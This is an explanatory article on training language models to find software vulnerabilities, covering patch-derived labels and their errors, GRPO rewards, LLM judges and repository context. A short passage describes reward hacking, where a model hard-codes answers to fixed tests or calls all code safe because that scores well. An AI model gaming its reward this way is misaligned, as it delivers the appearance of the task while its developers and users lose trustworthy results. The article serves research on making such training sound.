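# Training language models to find software vulnerabilities: code context, reward design and reward hacking

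## What does it mean to train a language model to find security flaws?

Vulnerability detection means finding flaws in software that an attacker could exploit. Programmers do it by reading code, by running static analysers (tools that search source code for risky patterns without executing it) and by fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Researchers now also train language models to read source code and write an analysis that ends by classifying the code as vulnerable or safe. Much of this research concerns C and C++, where programmers manage memory by hand and a small mistake can crash a program or expose it to attack. The specialised models are often small enough to run on a company's own machines, although much larger general-purpose models now find serious flaws too.

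### A flaw and its records

The C function below reserves a block of memory and fills it with zeros.

```c
char *make_buffer(size_t len)
{
    char *buf = malloc(len);
    memset(buf, 0, len);
    return buf;
}
```

The library function `malloc` returns the address of the new block, or the special value NULL when it cannot find enough memory. `make_buffer` never checks for NULL, so if the allocation fails, `memset` tries to write through NULL and the program normally crashes. Adding the line `if (buf == NULL) return NULL;` before the call to `memset` fixes the error.

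Whether the missing line is a security problem depends on where `len` comes from. If the program copies it from a field in a network message, an attacker can send an enormous length, make the allocation fail and crash the service. MITRE's *CWE-690*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists real cases of this kind. If every caller passes a small constant, the omission is still a bug, but an outsider has little way to exploit it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's page *Vulnerabilities* (2022) quotes the standard definition of a vulnerability, which requires that exploiting the weakness harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a remote crash harms availability.

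Once a vulnerability becomes public, it usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, each identifier refers to one specific vulnerability, and a CVE record holds the descriptive data about it. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) number refers to a type of mistake. The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* gives cross-site scripting and out-of-bounds writes as examples. The crash in `make_buffer` belongs under MITRE's *CWE-476*, null pointer dereference. It also fits CWE-252, unchecked return value, and MITRE treats the two as a chain in which the unchecked return value leads to the null pointer dereference. Two competent analysts can therefore file the same bug under different numbers, which makes it harder to grade a model by category.

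NIST also runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which lists every CVE and adds details such as severity scores and affected products. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST can no longer add these details to every CVE. Since 15 April 2026, it has prioritized CVEs that meet certain criteria and left the rest without immediate enrichment (NIST, 2026). Dataset builders take descriptions and weakness categories from the NVD, so future training sets may have less detailed records.

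### Labels from patches

To train a detector, researchers need many code samples that they already know to be vulnerable or safe. They can get these from the version histories of software projects. When a developer fixes a vulnerability, the history stores the change as a commit, and anyone can recover the code from just before and just after it. The two versions form a patch pair. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to label this code. Researchers collect fixing commits from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and bug trackers, then label the old version of each changed function as vulnerable. They label the new version as safe, along with the functions that the commit didn't change.

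Labelling functions automatically from commits is faster and cheaper than having experts label them by hand. The most accurate hand-labelled dataset that Ding and colleagues examined, SVEN, has 1,606 functions from nine CWE categories. Their own dataset, PrimeVul, applies automatic rules to commits and has 6,968 vulnerable functions from 140 categories. Patch pairs are also a demanding test because the vulnerable and fixed versions are nearly identical, so a model that relies on the general look of risky code will label both the same way.

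The recipe assumes that every function changed by a security fix was itself vulnerable. This assumption is weak because developers also tidy nearby code in the same commit, or adjust callers to match the repair. Ding and colleagues cite an earlier hand check in which only 25% of the "vulnerable" labels in BigVul, a popular dataset, were correct. Their stricter rules did much better on samples of 50 functions. Labels were 86% accurate when a function was accepted only if the commit changed no other function, and 92% accurate when changed functions were checked against the CVE description.

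*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, October 2026) is a far larger audit, covering all 35,849 functions that BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul label vulnerable. AI agents rebuilt the historical software and tried to trigger each supposed flaw. They confirmed 57.2% of the labels, corrected 19.0%, could not decide 22.3% and failed to measure the remaining 1.5%. The undecided and unmeasured functions may still be vulnerable, so if the agents' decisions are right, between 57% and 81% of the labels are correct. Two human reviewers who did not know the agents' decisions supported at least 90% of those they sampled.

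Some labels are wrong even when the commit is a genuine security fix. In CVE-2021-44758, an example from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026), the developers corrected a guard in one function, but the null pointer dereference it prevents happens in another, unchanged function. The standard method labels the function with the guard as vulnerable and the function that crashes as safe. Nobody has shown that the unchanged functions are free of other flaws, either. *Beyond the Diff* (2026), which presents a dataset of 503,332 functions with graded confidence in each label, acknowledges that this problem remains. In *VULPO*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) avoided it by discarding the unchanged functions and keeping only patch pairs.

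### Four tasks

People use "finding vulnerabilities" for at least four tasks, and success at one of them is weak evidence of success at another.

| Task | What the model receives | What it must return |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | A given function, sometimes with surrounding code | A verdict, vulnerable or safe |
| Localisation | A whole repository, meaning a project's full source code | The files, functions or lines that contain the flaw |
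| Explanation | Code, with or without a known location | The root cause and what follows from it |
| Triggering | Code it can build and run, often with the flaw's location | An input that sets the flaw off |

Classification is the easiest task to score and the easiest to get right by luck. In a test set made of patch pairs, half the samples are vulnerable, so random guessing is 50% accurate on average. A model may also correctly label `make_buffer` as vulnerable but base that answer on an overflow that doesn't exist.

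In localisation, the model must find the vulnerable code itself instead of being given a function to examine. *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 350 million to 3 billion parameters to do this. The model receives a description of a CWE category and read-only terminal access to a repository, then searches, opens files and submits the paths it suspects. On 500 tasks from 290 real repositories, the largest of these models reached an F1 score of 0.223 for naming the right files, slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5.5. F1 combines the share of submitted files that are right with the share of right files that the model submitted, and a perfect score is 1, so even strong models do poorly on this task. The paper also points out that well-known security benchmarks such as CyberGym give the model the vulnerability's location, so a good result on them is little evidence that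 a model can search for one.

Triggering the flaw gives the strongest evidence. In Zhang and Chen's procedure, an agent rebuilds the old version with instrumentation that reports invalid memory accesses, looks for an input that reaches the suspect function and then the suspect operation, and checks for an actual violation. It then runs the same input on the fixed version. A violation that disappears after the fix is strong evidence of a flaw, but a failed search is weak evidence against one, because the agent may have tried too few inputs. A crash also leaves the cause unexplained, since runtime tools of this kind report the error condition but not the original mistake, as MITRE notes in its entry on null pointer dereference.

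### From imitation to reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. Each example pairs some code with a good analysis, often written by a larger "teacher" model, and training adjusts the model to make each successive token (a word or part of a word) of that analysis more probable. *From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) identifies a weakness of this method for vulnerability work. The model sees only good analyses, so it gets no practice in telling them from flawed ones. This matters because the vulnerable and patched versions of a piece of code may differ by a single line.

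Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) doesn't use a frozen copy. It adds a term to the ordinary imitation loss that raises the odds of the better answer relative to those of the worse. Both methods normally keep the same pairs throughout training, so the pairs don't cover the new mistakes the model begins to make as it improves.

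On-policy reinforcement learning trains a model on answers generated by its current version. The model generates several answers, called rollouts, to the same prompt. A reward rule gives each rollout a numerical score, and the training program updates the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then generates the next batch.

Both *VULPO* and *From SFT to RL* use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. GRPO compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. If rollout *i* earns reward r_i, its advantage is

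A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the prompt is `make_buffer`, with a length field that outsiders control, and we sample eight rollouts. A correct verdict earns +1 and a wrong one −1. If two rollouts correctly answer "vulnerable" and six answer "safe", the mean reward is (2 − 6)/8 = −0.5. The correct rollouts are 1.5 above the mean and the wrong ones 0.5 below it, so the variance is (2 × 2.25 + 6 × 0.25)/8 = 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 1.5/0.87, or about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Some programs divide by seven instead of eight when they compute the variance, which gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists that convention among the things that affect the estimate.

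Every token in a rollout shares the rollout's advantage, so the update makes the whole text of the two correct answers, including the reasoning, more probable and the whole text of the six wrong answers less probable. The full GRPO objective also limits how far one update can move the model. It can include a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but Li, Yu and Wang set that penalty to zero.

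| Correct rollouts out of eight | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Training on code that is far too hard for the model therefore wastes computing time. When almost all the rollouts earn the same reward, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it enlarges the advantages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this bias. The size of the penalty makes no difference in this example. Giving wrong verdicts 0 instead of −1 leaves every number in the table unchanged, because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

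### Rewards, judges and reward hacking

GRPO works with any numerical reward, so the choice of reward rule largely determines what the model learns. An outcome reward, such as the +1 and −1 above, depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful analysis. A process reward also depends on the quality of the analysis. General work on reasoning uses the term more narrowly. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for separate scores on each step. Vulnerability researchers use it more loosely, and the process reward in *From SFT to RL* is one number for the whole answer, which combines scores for the type of flaw, its location and the explanation.

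Liu and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether more detailed rewards work better. Step-by-step scores help in picking the best of several finished answers, but during reinforcement learning a reward based only on the outcome can beat them, partly because step scores are noisier and the model can exploit the noise.

Simple code can check whether a verdict matches a label, but not whether a written analysis names the right root cause. For that, researchers use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the first one's answer. In *From SFT to RL*, the judge is GPT-OSS-120B, roughly thirty times the size of the 4-billion-parameter model being trained. It grades each analysis using the CVE description, the commit message and the patch. Grading is easier than detection because the judge is given the reference answer, but it can still make mistakes, and errors in the reference material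 can make its grades wrong too.

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted. Suppose a model must write a sorting program and is rewarded when the program passes ten fixed tests. A program that recognises those ten inputs and prints stored answers earns the full reward but cannot sort anything else. The model can learn to write such a program without intending to cheat, because training strengthens whatever scores well. A model trained to find vulnerabilities can take similar shortcuts, such as calling all code safe if that answer is rewarded often enough.

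### Fuzzing came first

Vulnerability researchers have used reinforcement learning mainly for fuzzing. Caro Vásquez, Figueroa Flores and Marquez Ortega (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Software Vulnerability Analysis*, searched for peer-reviewed studies published from 2015 to July 2026 and kept 21. Fifteen concern fuzzing and guided exploration. Three concern direct detection, and only one of these systems, RLFD, locates flaws at the level of individual statements. The other three cover generating unit tests, choosing which execution paths to explore in a program, and testing robotic aircraft.

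The imbalance exists because a fuzzer's attempts can be scored automatically. The fuzzer repeatedly changes an input and runs the program, and each run yields a score, such as whether the input reached code that no earlier input had reached. A model that only reads code gets no such signal, so somebody has to supply a label.

Caro Vásquez and colleagues also doubt that reinforcement learning contributes much to some of the detection work. One of the three systems, ProRLearn, makes a single decision per function and receives a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it does not, which they consider close to ordinary supervised classification. By contrast, RLFD goes through the code line by line, using its earlier decisions, and receives a reward for the whole sequence based on how well the lines it marked overlap with the vulnerable ones. The objection is weaker for a language model that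 writes a long analysis before its verdict, because sampling can produce reasoning that no training example contained. It still partly applies if the reward ignores that reasoning.

None of the 21 studies uses GRPO, and the review does not include *VULPO*, *From SFT to RL* or *Antares*, so its count understates recent activity. Its remark about labels still applies to the newer work, because rewards frequently come from labelled data. In supervised training, a wrong label adds one bad example to imitate, but under GRPO with a verdict reward, it reverses the sign of the advantages, so training suppresses the rollouts in which the model read the code correctly.

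## Why is one function usually not enough to judge whether code is vulnerable?

CVE-2025-21982 is a null pointer dereference in a Linux driver that controls the input and output pins of Nuvoton NPCM8XX chips. The driver's function `npcm8xx_gpio_fw()` creates a text label for each bank of pins by calling `devm_kasprintf()`, and it used to carry on without checking the result. Charles Han (2025) posted the patch that added the check. With the variable names shortened and the new lines marked by a plus sign, the change is:

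```c
    gc->label = devm_kasprintf(dev, GFP_KERNEL, "%pfw", child);
+   if (gc->label == NULL)
+       return -ENOMEM;
    gc->dbg_show = npcmgpio_dbg_show;
```

Someone who sees only `npcm8xx_gpio_fw()` can work out that `devm_kasprintf()` formats some text and that the driver stores the result as a label. The argument `GFP_KERNEL`, a standard option for requesting kernel memory, suggests that the call allocates memory. But the reader cannot see what the call returns when the allocation fails. That depends on the code of `devm_kasprintf()`, which calls another helper, `devm_kvasprintf()`. This second helper may return NULL. If it returned a fixed fallback string instead, the same calling code would be correct.

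Kernel developers can learn from the manual page, Debian's *devm_kasprintf* (2017), that the function returns NULL on failure, so they don't need to read either helper. A large model may have learned this in training, but a small one may not have. In *VULPO*, Li and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, consistently labels unchecked calls as safe when the prompt includes only the caller. It finds the missing check when the prompt also includes the code of both helpers. The paper presents this as an illustration and gives no success rate.

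Even with the helpers' code, a reader can't tell whether anything crashes, because the lines above store the label without reading it. The Linux kernel's shared code for such pins reads it later, when a driver registers them. One line replaces a missing label with the word "unknown", which is harmless. Another passes the label to `strcmp()`, a text comparison function that cannot handle NULL, but only if a global list of pins to reserve has entries. A crash on that path therefore requires a failed allocation and a non-empty list, and a reader of the driver function can't see either. Whether an outsider could cause the allocation to fail is a separate question. NVD's *CVE-2025-21982 Detail* (2025) lists the flaw under CWE-476 but has no severity score from NIST.

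### A review of 300 functions

In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2025) measured how common this dependence is. They first surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection, published in leading software engineering and security venues between 2020 and 2024. In 71 of them, the model had to classify a single function. The two most popular datasets were BigVul and Devign, each used in 36 papers. The researchers took 100 random functions labelled vulnerable from each of these datasets and from the newer DiverseVul.

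Two security researchers independently reviewed all 300 functions, which took more than 150 hours. For each function, they read the fixing commit and any CVE report, and had 15 minutes to decide whether the function was the source of a vulnerability. They agreed on 82% of the functions and settled the rest by discussion. For each function judged vulnerable, they then decided whether a reader could identify the flaw from its code alone. They agreed on 98% of these decisions.

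Only 151 of the 300 functions were truly vulnerable, and judging each of those 151 required information from outside the function. With a sample of this size, self-contained vulnerabilities could still make up as much as about 2% of the vulnerable functions, so these datasets may contain some, but they must be rare. The table adds up the counts that *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* gives for each dataset.

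| What the reader needs to know | Functions | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What another function does or returns | 73 | 48% | CVE-2019-14816: a buffer overflow depends on what `cfg80211_find_vendor_ie` returns |
| What callers pass as arguments | 64 | 42% | CVE-2013-6800: the function crashes only if the argument `sprinc` is NULL |
| Global variables and macros | 9 | 6% | CVE-2014-8158: the compiler includes a fixed-size buffer only if the macro `HAVE_VLA` is undefined |
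| Type declarations | 3 | 2% | CVE-2013-0892: an integer overflow depends on the size of a `PP_Flash_MenuItem` |
| The system the program runs on | 2 | 1% | Whether a certain file exists in a directory |

The split between the two largest categories partly reflects a labelling rule. When developers could have fixed a flaw in either the caller or the called function, the researchers labelled only the called function vulnerable. If that function reads through an unchecked pointer, the missing information is what its callers pass. If the researchers had labelled the caller vulnerable instead, the missing information would be how the called function uses the pointer. The reader needs both functions either way, so the rule has little effect on the main result.

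The researchers also asked whether a function's code is enough to establish a flaw, which is a stricter standard than making a good guess. A reader of `make_buffer` can reasonably suspect that some caller passes a length from the network, but cannot confirm it.

*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) found that two recent general-purpose models could detect vulnerabilities from a single function and stayed accurate when the context varied, but adding the code of called functions cut GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy on C from 75.6% to 51.0%. Neither result means that the function alone was enough to prove the flaw, because a model can guess well from partial information and extra code can make its guesses worse.

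Functions labelled safe have the same problem. Risse and colleagues sampled 30 of them from each dataset and tried to invent a reasonable context in which each would make a program vulnerable. They succeeded for 82 of the 90. For example, `HTTP_Clone` has no known vulnerability in its own project, the web cache Varnish, but dereferences a null pointer in the program they built around it. This is weaker evidence than the 151 real cases, because the researchers decided which contexts were reasonable, and a careless enough caller can break almost any C function that takes a pointer. But it does mean that the label "safe" applies to a function only within a particular program.

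### How datasets hide the missing context

A dataset built from patches has a definite label for every function, even when nobody could derive that label from the function's code. Many of the labels are also wrong. In the review, 39% of the "vulnerable" labels were correct in BigVul, 47% in Devign and 65% in DiverseVul. Risse and colleagues traced the 146 wrong ones to three causes:

- In 71 cases, developers had changed the function to fit a repair made elsewhere.
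- In 41 cases, the dataset's builders had misidentified the commit as a security fix. Devign accounts for 27 of these, because its builders found commits only by searching their messages for security-related keywords.
- In 34 cases, the edit had nothing to do with the fix, such as a change to whitespace or comments.

These error rates depend partly on which functions count as vulnerable. Croft and colleagues had earlier found about 80% of Devign's labels accurate. Risse and colleagues suggest that this figure is higher than theirs because it includes "safe" labels, which are more often correct, and because Croft and colleagues accepted a function as vulnerable even if it only called a vulnerable one.

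Ding and colleagues designed PrimeVul to reduce such errors. They merged BigVul, DiverseVul and two other collections, but left out Devign's data because many of its commits were unrelated to security. They then removed spaces, line breaks and duplicate functions. In BigVul, 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions were exact copies of training functions, so a model could get those right from memory.

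PrimeVul accepts a function as vulnerable if it was the only function its commit changed, if the CVE description names it, or if the description names its file and the commit changed no other function in that file. Ding and colleagues discarded commits with no qualifying function. They then sorted the rest by date, so that models train on older commits and are tested on newer ones.

Scores fell sharply on PrimeVul, the cleaner dataset. StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 68% when trained and tested on BigVul. The same trained model scored 3% on PrimeVul, and training on PrimeVul instead raised the score only to 18%.

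The stricter rules improve the labels but do not supply the missing context. A fix may change only one function even when the evidence that it was needed is in other code. Han's patch, for example, changes only `npcm8xx_gpio_fw()`, so it would qualify under PrimeVul's single-function rule. The rules probably also leave the dataset with too few flaws that obviously span several functions, because a commit that repairs many functions qualifies only if the CVE description identifies one of them.

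*Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two such vulnerabilities in PrimeVul. In CVE-2018-5814, the Linux function `put_busid_priv()` releases a lock, and the fix adds a check that the lock's owner exists. The original function looks correct on its own because only the error-handling code that calls it shows that the pointer to the owner may be NULL. In CVE-2021-46666, the fix changes one line of a MariaDB function that returns whether an expression is constant. The line has no visible connection to security, but the query optimiser relies on the function's result when it moves conditions around a query, and a wrong result can crash the server.

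In CVE-2021-44758, the patch and the failing operation are in different functions. Earlier work cited by Risse and colleagues found the same split in about a quarter of the vulnerabilities studied.

### High scores from word counts

Published models score surprisingly well on these functions if the functions contain too little information. Risse and colleagues tested one explanation by training a simple classifier using only how often each word occurred in a function, without the word order or code structure. Training and evaluation took 30 minutes on a laptop. The last column below is a baseline calculated from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset.

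| Dataset and measure | Best published model | Word counts only | Always answering "vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul, F1 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign, F1 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Devign, accuracy | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| DiverseVul, F1 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

On BigVul, word counts come close to the best published model and far exceed the baseline, so the dataset must contain surface features that predict its labels. Variable names and the names of library functions are known examples of such features. The evidence from Devign is weaker. Almost half of its functions are labelled vulnerable, so answering "vulnerable" every time earns a higher F1 score than word counts do. Accuracy is more informative there, and word counts reach 63%, compared with 52% for always answering "safe". On DiverseVul, word counts barely beat the baseline, so the published model must be using something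 else.

Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that published models use these shortcuts. But if 61 of every 100 "vulnerable" labels in BigVul are wrong, a model with an F1 score of 0.96 on it must be reproducing most of the wrong labels too, which is another reason to doubt the score. A reward for matching such labels would strengthen the model's reliance on whatever features predict them, whether or not those features relate to security.

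### Findings that state their conditions

Analysing one function at a time can still be useful if each finding includes the conditions it depends on. Researchers in static analysis distinguish manifest bugs, which a tool can report without assuming anything about the callers, from latent bugs, which appear only under certain calling conditions. For `make_buffer`, a conditional finding would be that the function crashes if the allocation fails, and that this is a vulnerability if an outsider controls `len`. A reviewer can then check the callers.

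Risse and colleagues considered several alternatives to the plain verdict. A model could abstain when the function is not enough, but on their sample it would have to abstain on every real vulnerability. It could classify whole files, but a warning about a file is harder to act on. It could receive the entire repository, but if the benchmark had surface shortcuts, models could still score well by using them and ignoring the extra code. Or it could describe a context in which the function would be vulnerable, which could then be compared with the real context.

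Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, developed the last of these ideas. Their tool, Creed, involves no additional training. It uses a single prompt to take a language model through several steps, which they illustrate with a login function that had a real vulnerability, CVE-2026-25222:

1. The model identifies what the code does. The login function returns the same error for an unknown user and for a wrong password.
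2. It infers what the developer assumed, in this case that an attacker cannot tell the two situations apart.
3. It judges whether the assumption is reasonable. Identical error messages are standard security practice, so this one is.
4. It works out when the assumption would fail. The function does the slow work of hashing a password only if the user exists, so the response time can reveal which accounts are real.

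The model reports a finding if the assumption is unreasonable or could fail, and gives the root cause and the conditions for exploitation. Some assumptions are wrong under any conditions. For example, a payment function in CVE-2026-2010 assumed that anyone on the same site was allowed to cancel a payment. Liu and Böhme call such flaws context-independent, although an ownership check in a caller could still prevent the abuse.

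Ordinary accuracy doesn't suit a tool that makes several conditional findings per function, so they defined two other measures:

Recall = known vulnerabilities with at least one matching finding / all known vulnerabilities

Overhead = all findings / known vulnerabilities with at least one matching finding

A finding matches if its explanation is consistent with the CVE description, the commit message and the patch. GPT-5.4 judged the findings, and the researchers checked every match it accepted. Overhead is a pessimistic measure of a reviewer's work because it counts every finding that doesn't match as a false alarm.

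The test set contains 50 vulnerable functions in ten programming languages, from CVEs disclosed between September 2025 and March 2026. Liu and Böhme selected candidates with PrimeVul's two rules and checked them by hand. They discarded 10 of the 60 functions they examined because the root cause was outside the function. Every tool in the comparison ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Tool | Vulnerabilities found, out of 50 | Findings | Overhead |
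|---|---|---|---|
| Creed | 39 | 310 | 7.9 |
| Security prompt with the model's thinking mode on | 34 | 384 | 11.3 |
| Step-by-step prompt adapted from PrimeVul | 27 | 141 | 5.2 |
| VulTrial, in which several agents debate each finding | 21 | 69 | 3.3 |
| RepoAudit, which analyses the full repository | 1 | 8 | 8.0 |

RepoAudit looks for only a few types of memory error, and just two of the 50 vulnerabilities were of a type and in a language that it supports, so its result is not evidence against repository context. Creed found the most vulnerabilities, including 36 of the 50 within its first three findings for each function. Some of the vulnerabilities it missed can only be recognised with knowledge that is not in the code. For example, recognising CVE-2026-32761 requires knowing the application's rule that users who aren't allowed to download a file aren't allowed to share it either.

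The overhead would be much higher in ordinary use, because every function in this test had a known vulnerability. PrimeVul has about 33 functions labelled safe for each vulnerable one. If Creed reported as many findings on the functions labelled safe as it did here, about six per function, a reviewer would read roughly 270 findings for each known vulnerability it caught. Some of the other findings would be real flaws that nobody had recorded.

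To see how often that happens, Liu and Böhme examined the first finding for each of the 50 functions. Of these, 37 were real, with 23 matching the known vulnerability and 14 describing another one. In ten of the 13 false alarms, the model had derived the condition correctly, but a caller or a protective function called from the code kept it from occurring. Reading the surrounding code would have ruled those out. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports that, on the JitVul benchmark, agents that fetched callers and callees on demand were better than plain models at telling vulnerable code from its fixed version, although the plain models often had higher F1 scores.

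## How does a model get the context it needs from a repository?

A model can recognise the flaw in `npcm8xx_gpio_fw()` once it can read two helper functions from elsewhere in the Linux source code. The difficulty is choosing those two from the many thousands of functions in the kernel. One solution is a program that extracts related code by fixed rules and puts it in the prompt before the model starts. Another is to let the model work as an agent, using tools to search the repository and choose what to read. Extraction is repeatable and takes little computation, but it applies the same rules to every function. An agent can investigate a specific suspected flaw across files, but it uses far more computation and can look in the wrong places.

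### Extracting context in advance

In *VULPO*, Li and colleagues built a dataset called ContextVul by extraction. They took the patch pairs from PrimeVul and from SecVulEval, another collection of C and C++ vulnerabilities. They filled in missing commit and CVE details, merged the two collections and removed duplicates. They also deleted all comments, because a comment can mention the CVE that the code relates to. For each function, their program then does the following:

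1. It checks out the right commit, so that the rest of the repository matches that version of the function.
2. Where possible, it creates a compilation database, which records how to compile each source file. These settings matter because a macro, a name that the compiler replaces with other text, can switch whole blocks of C code on or off.
3. It parses the code with Clang, a widely used C and C++ compiler, to get a tree of the code's structure.
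4. It collects the functions within two hops in the call graph, which is a map of which functions call which. It also collects type definitions, macros, global variables and the lines that include other files.
5. If Clang fails, usually because the build settings are incomplete or the code needs an unsupported environment, the program uses an analysis tool called Joern instead. Joern builds a code property graph, which combines the code's structure, the order in which statements can run and the flow of data between them.

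The two-hop limit happens to be enough for CVE-2025-21982, because the helper that may return NULL is two calls away from the driver function. If a flaw depended on code three calls away, the context would lack the code needed to identify it.

ContextVul has 19,700 samples, or 9,850 patch pairs. Li and colleagues split them by the date of the fix, with 15,760 samples for training and 1,970 each for validation and testing. The same group built a very similar dataset, OpenVul, for *From SFT to RL*. It has 19,532 samples from 775 projects and 179 CWE categories. A function in OpenVul averages 729 tokens and its context averages 1,270, though some samples have no context. With the instructions added, the average input is 2,242 tokens and the longest is 16,292.

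Two of the researchers checked 100 random samples from ContextVul and 400 from OpenVul by hand. In both checks, the extracted context was correct more than 95% of the time. The program usually collects the code it is supposed to collect, but that code may still be too little to reveal the flaw. For example, the prompt in *From SFT to RL* includes the functions that the target calls but not the functions that call it. It therefore omits the arguments that callers pass, which Risse and colleagues often found to be the missing information.

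Neither *VULPO* nor *From SFT to RL* reports retraining the model without the context, so their results don't show how much of the models' improvement comes from the context.

### Context that reveals or hides the answer

Researchers building a dataset already have the patch and can use it to choose the context, as the CORRECT dataset does, according to Li and colleagues. If a program finds which variable a patch changed and collects only the code that handles that variable, the selection reveals where the flaw is. A model could score well on such a test and do much worse on new code, which has no patch yet.

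Another mistake is to give both halves of a patch pair the same context, as CORRECT and the SeCodePLT dataset do. Suppose developers repair `make_buffer` by replacing `malloc` with a new function, `checked_alloc`, which stops the program safely when memory runs out. Context from the old version doesn't include `checked_alloc`, so the model can't confirm that the repair works. Context from the new version shows the model a safe function that nothing in the vulnerable half calls, which is a strong hint that something is missing. ContextVul avoids both problems by extracting context separately for each version, without using the patch.

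Li and colleagues also report that several datasets described as context-level, including JitVul, ReposVul and SecVulEval, have little or no context for many of their samples. This criticism is less serious for JitVul, which is designed for agents that fetch context themselves.

### Does more context improve the verdict?

In *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, Li and colleagues at Singapore Management University extracted callers, callees and global variables for 23,904 functions from 883 repositories. They found 187,170 callees, nearly eight per function, but only 19,858 callers, fewer than one per function. Even a program that looks for callers may therefore give the model few of them.

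The researchers first trained two small code models, CodeBERT and UniXcoder, to label functions as vulnerable or safe without writing any analysis. They compared three inputs: the function alone, the function with raw context, and the function with selected context. To select context, GPT-4.1 wrote a short security profile of each context item. A caller's profile, for example, covers where the caller's data comes from and whether the caller validates it. GPT-4.1 then ranked the items by relevance to the function, and the program kept the highest-ranked ones that fit in the input. The table gives the accuracy on balanced test sets, where guessing scores 50%.

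| Dataset | Model | Function only | Raw context | Selected context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 53.2% | 52.5% | 52.1% |
| PrimeVul | UniXcoder | 56.7% | 54.2% | 55.3% |
| TitanVul | CodeBERT | 54.4% | 53.9% | 52.9% |
| TitanVul | UniXcoder | 63.7% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| CleanVul | CodeBERT | 55.7% | 52.5% | 52.6% |
| CleanVul | UniXcoder | 58.2% | 55.2% | 54.8% |

Both kinds of context lowered accuracy in every row, and selected context did no better overall than raw context. Some of the larger changes were in how often a model flagged functions as vulnerable. On PrimeVul, CodeBERT detected 63% of the vulnerable functions from the function alone, 73% with raw context and 27% with selected context, while its accuracy barely changed.

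The experiment's input could not exceed 1,024 tokens, which is less than OpenVul's average context alone, so a long function left almost no room for anything else. The result is good evidence that extra code doesn't help a small classifier with a short input, but weak evidence about larger models that can read more and write out their reasoning.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a code model with 32 billion parameters, to write a structured explanation before its verdict. With selected context, it reached 67.8% on PrimeVul. It reached 65.4% without the selection step, and 52.5% with selected context but no training in reasoning. The pattern was the same on the other two datasets. Removing selection lowered the score by 1.6 to 2.4 points, and removing the reasoning training lowered it by 12.5 to 21.4 points.

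Training in reasoning therefore accounts for most of the improvement. The contribution of context is harder to determine because the paper does not explicitly state what the model received when the selection step was removed. If it received only the function, context added about two points. If it received raw context, the comparison measures the benefit of selecting context but not the benefit of providing it in the first place.

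### Agents that fetch callers and callees

VulEval, a benchmark from 2024, was an early attempt to test models with code from the whole repository. It gives the model the target function and the five callers and callees whose wording is most similar to it. *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (Yildiz, Teo and colleagues, 2025) criticizes VulEval for treating every function in a repository as a target, which takes a lot of compute, and for having no patch pairs. The paper also points out that VulEval counts a caller or callee as relevant only if the fixing commit changed it too, which is often wrong.

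Their own benchmark, JitVul, is named after just-in-time detection, in which a tool checks only the functions that a commit has just changed. It has 879 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions from PrimeVul, each with a different CVE, covering 91 CWE categories. Each vulnerable version comes with the repository as it was when the function took its vulnerable form, and each fixed version comes with the repository as it was just after the fix. The repositories contain nearly 3,000 code files on average.

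Yildiz and colleagues compared three approaches: showing the model only the function, using VulEval's fixed retrieval, and using an agent. The agent alternates between writing its thoughts and calling one of three tools, which list a function's callers, list its callees or return a function's code. The table gives the share of patch pairs for which both verdicts were right. The longer prompt includes an instruction to work step by step and ten worked pairs of examples.

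| Method | GPT-4o-mini, basic prompt | GPT-4o-mini, longer prompt | GPT-4o, basic prompt | GPT-4o, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function only | 3.4% | 11.8% | 1.0% | 17.6% |
| Fixed retrieval | 2.1% | 4.7% | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| Agent | 12.6% | 14.3% | 17.6% | 18.9% |

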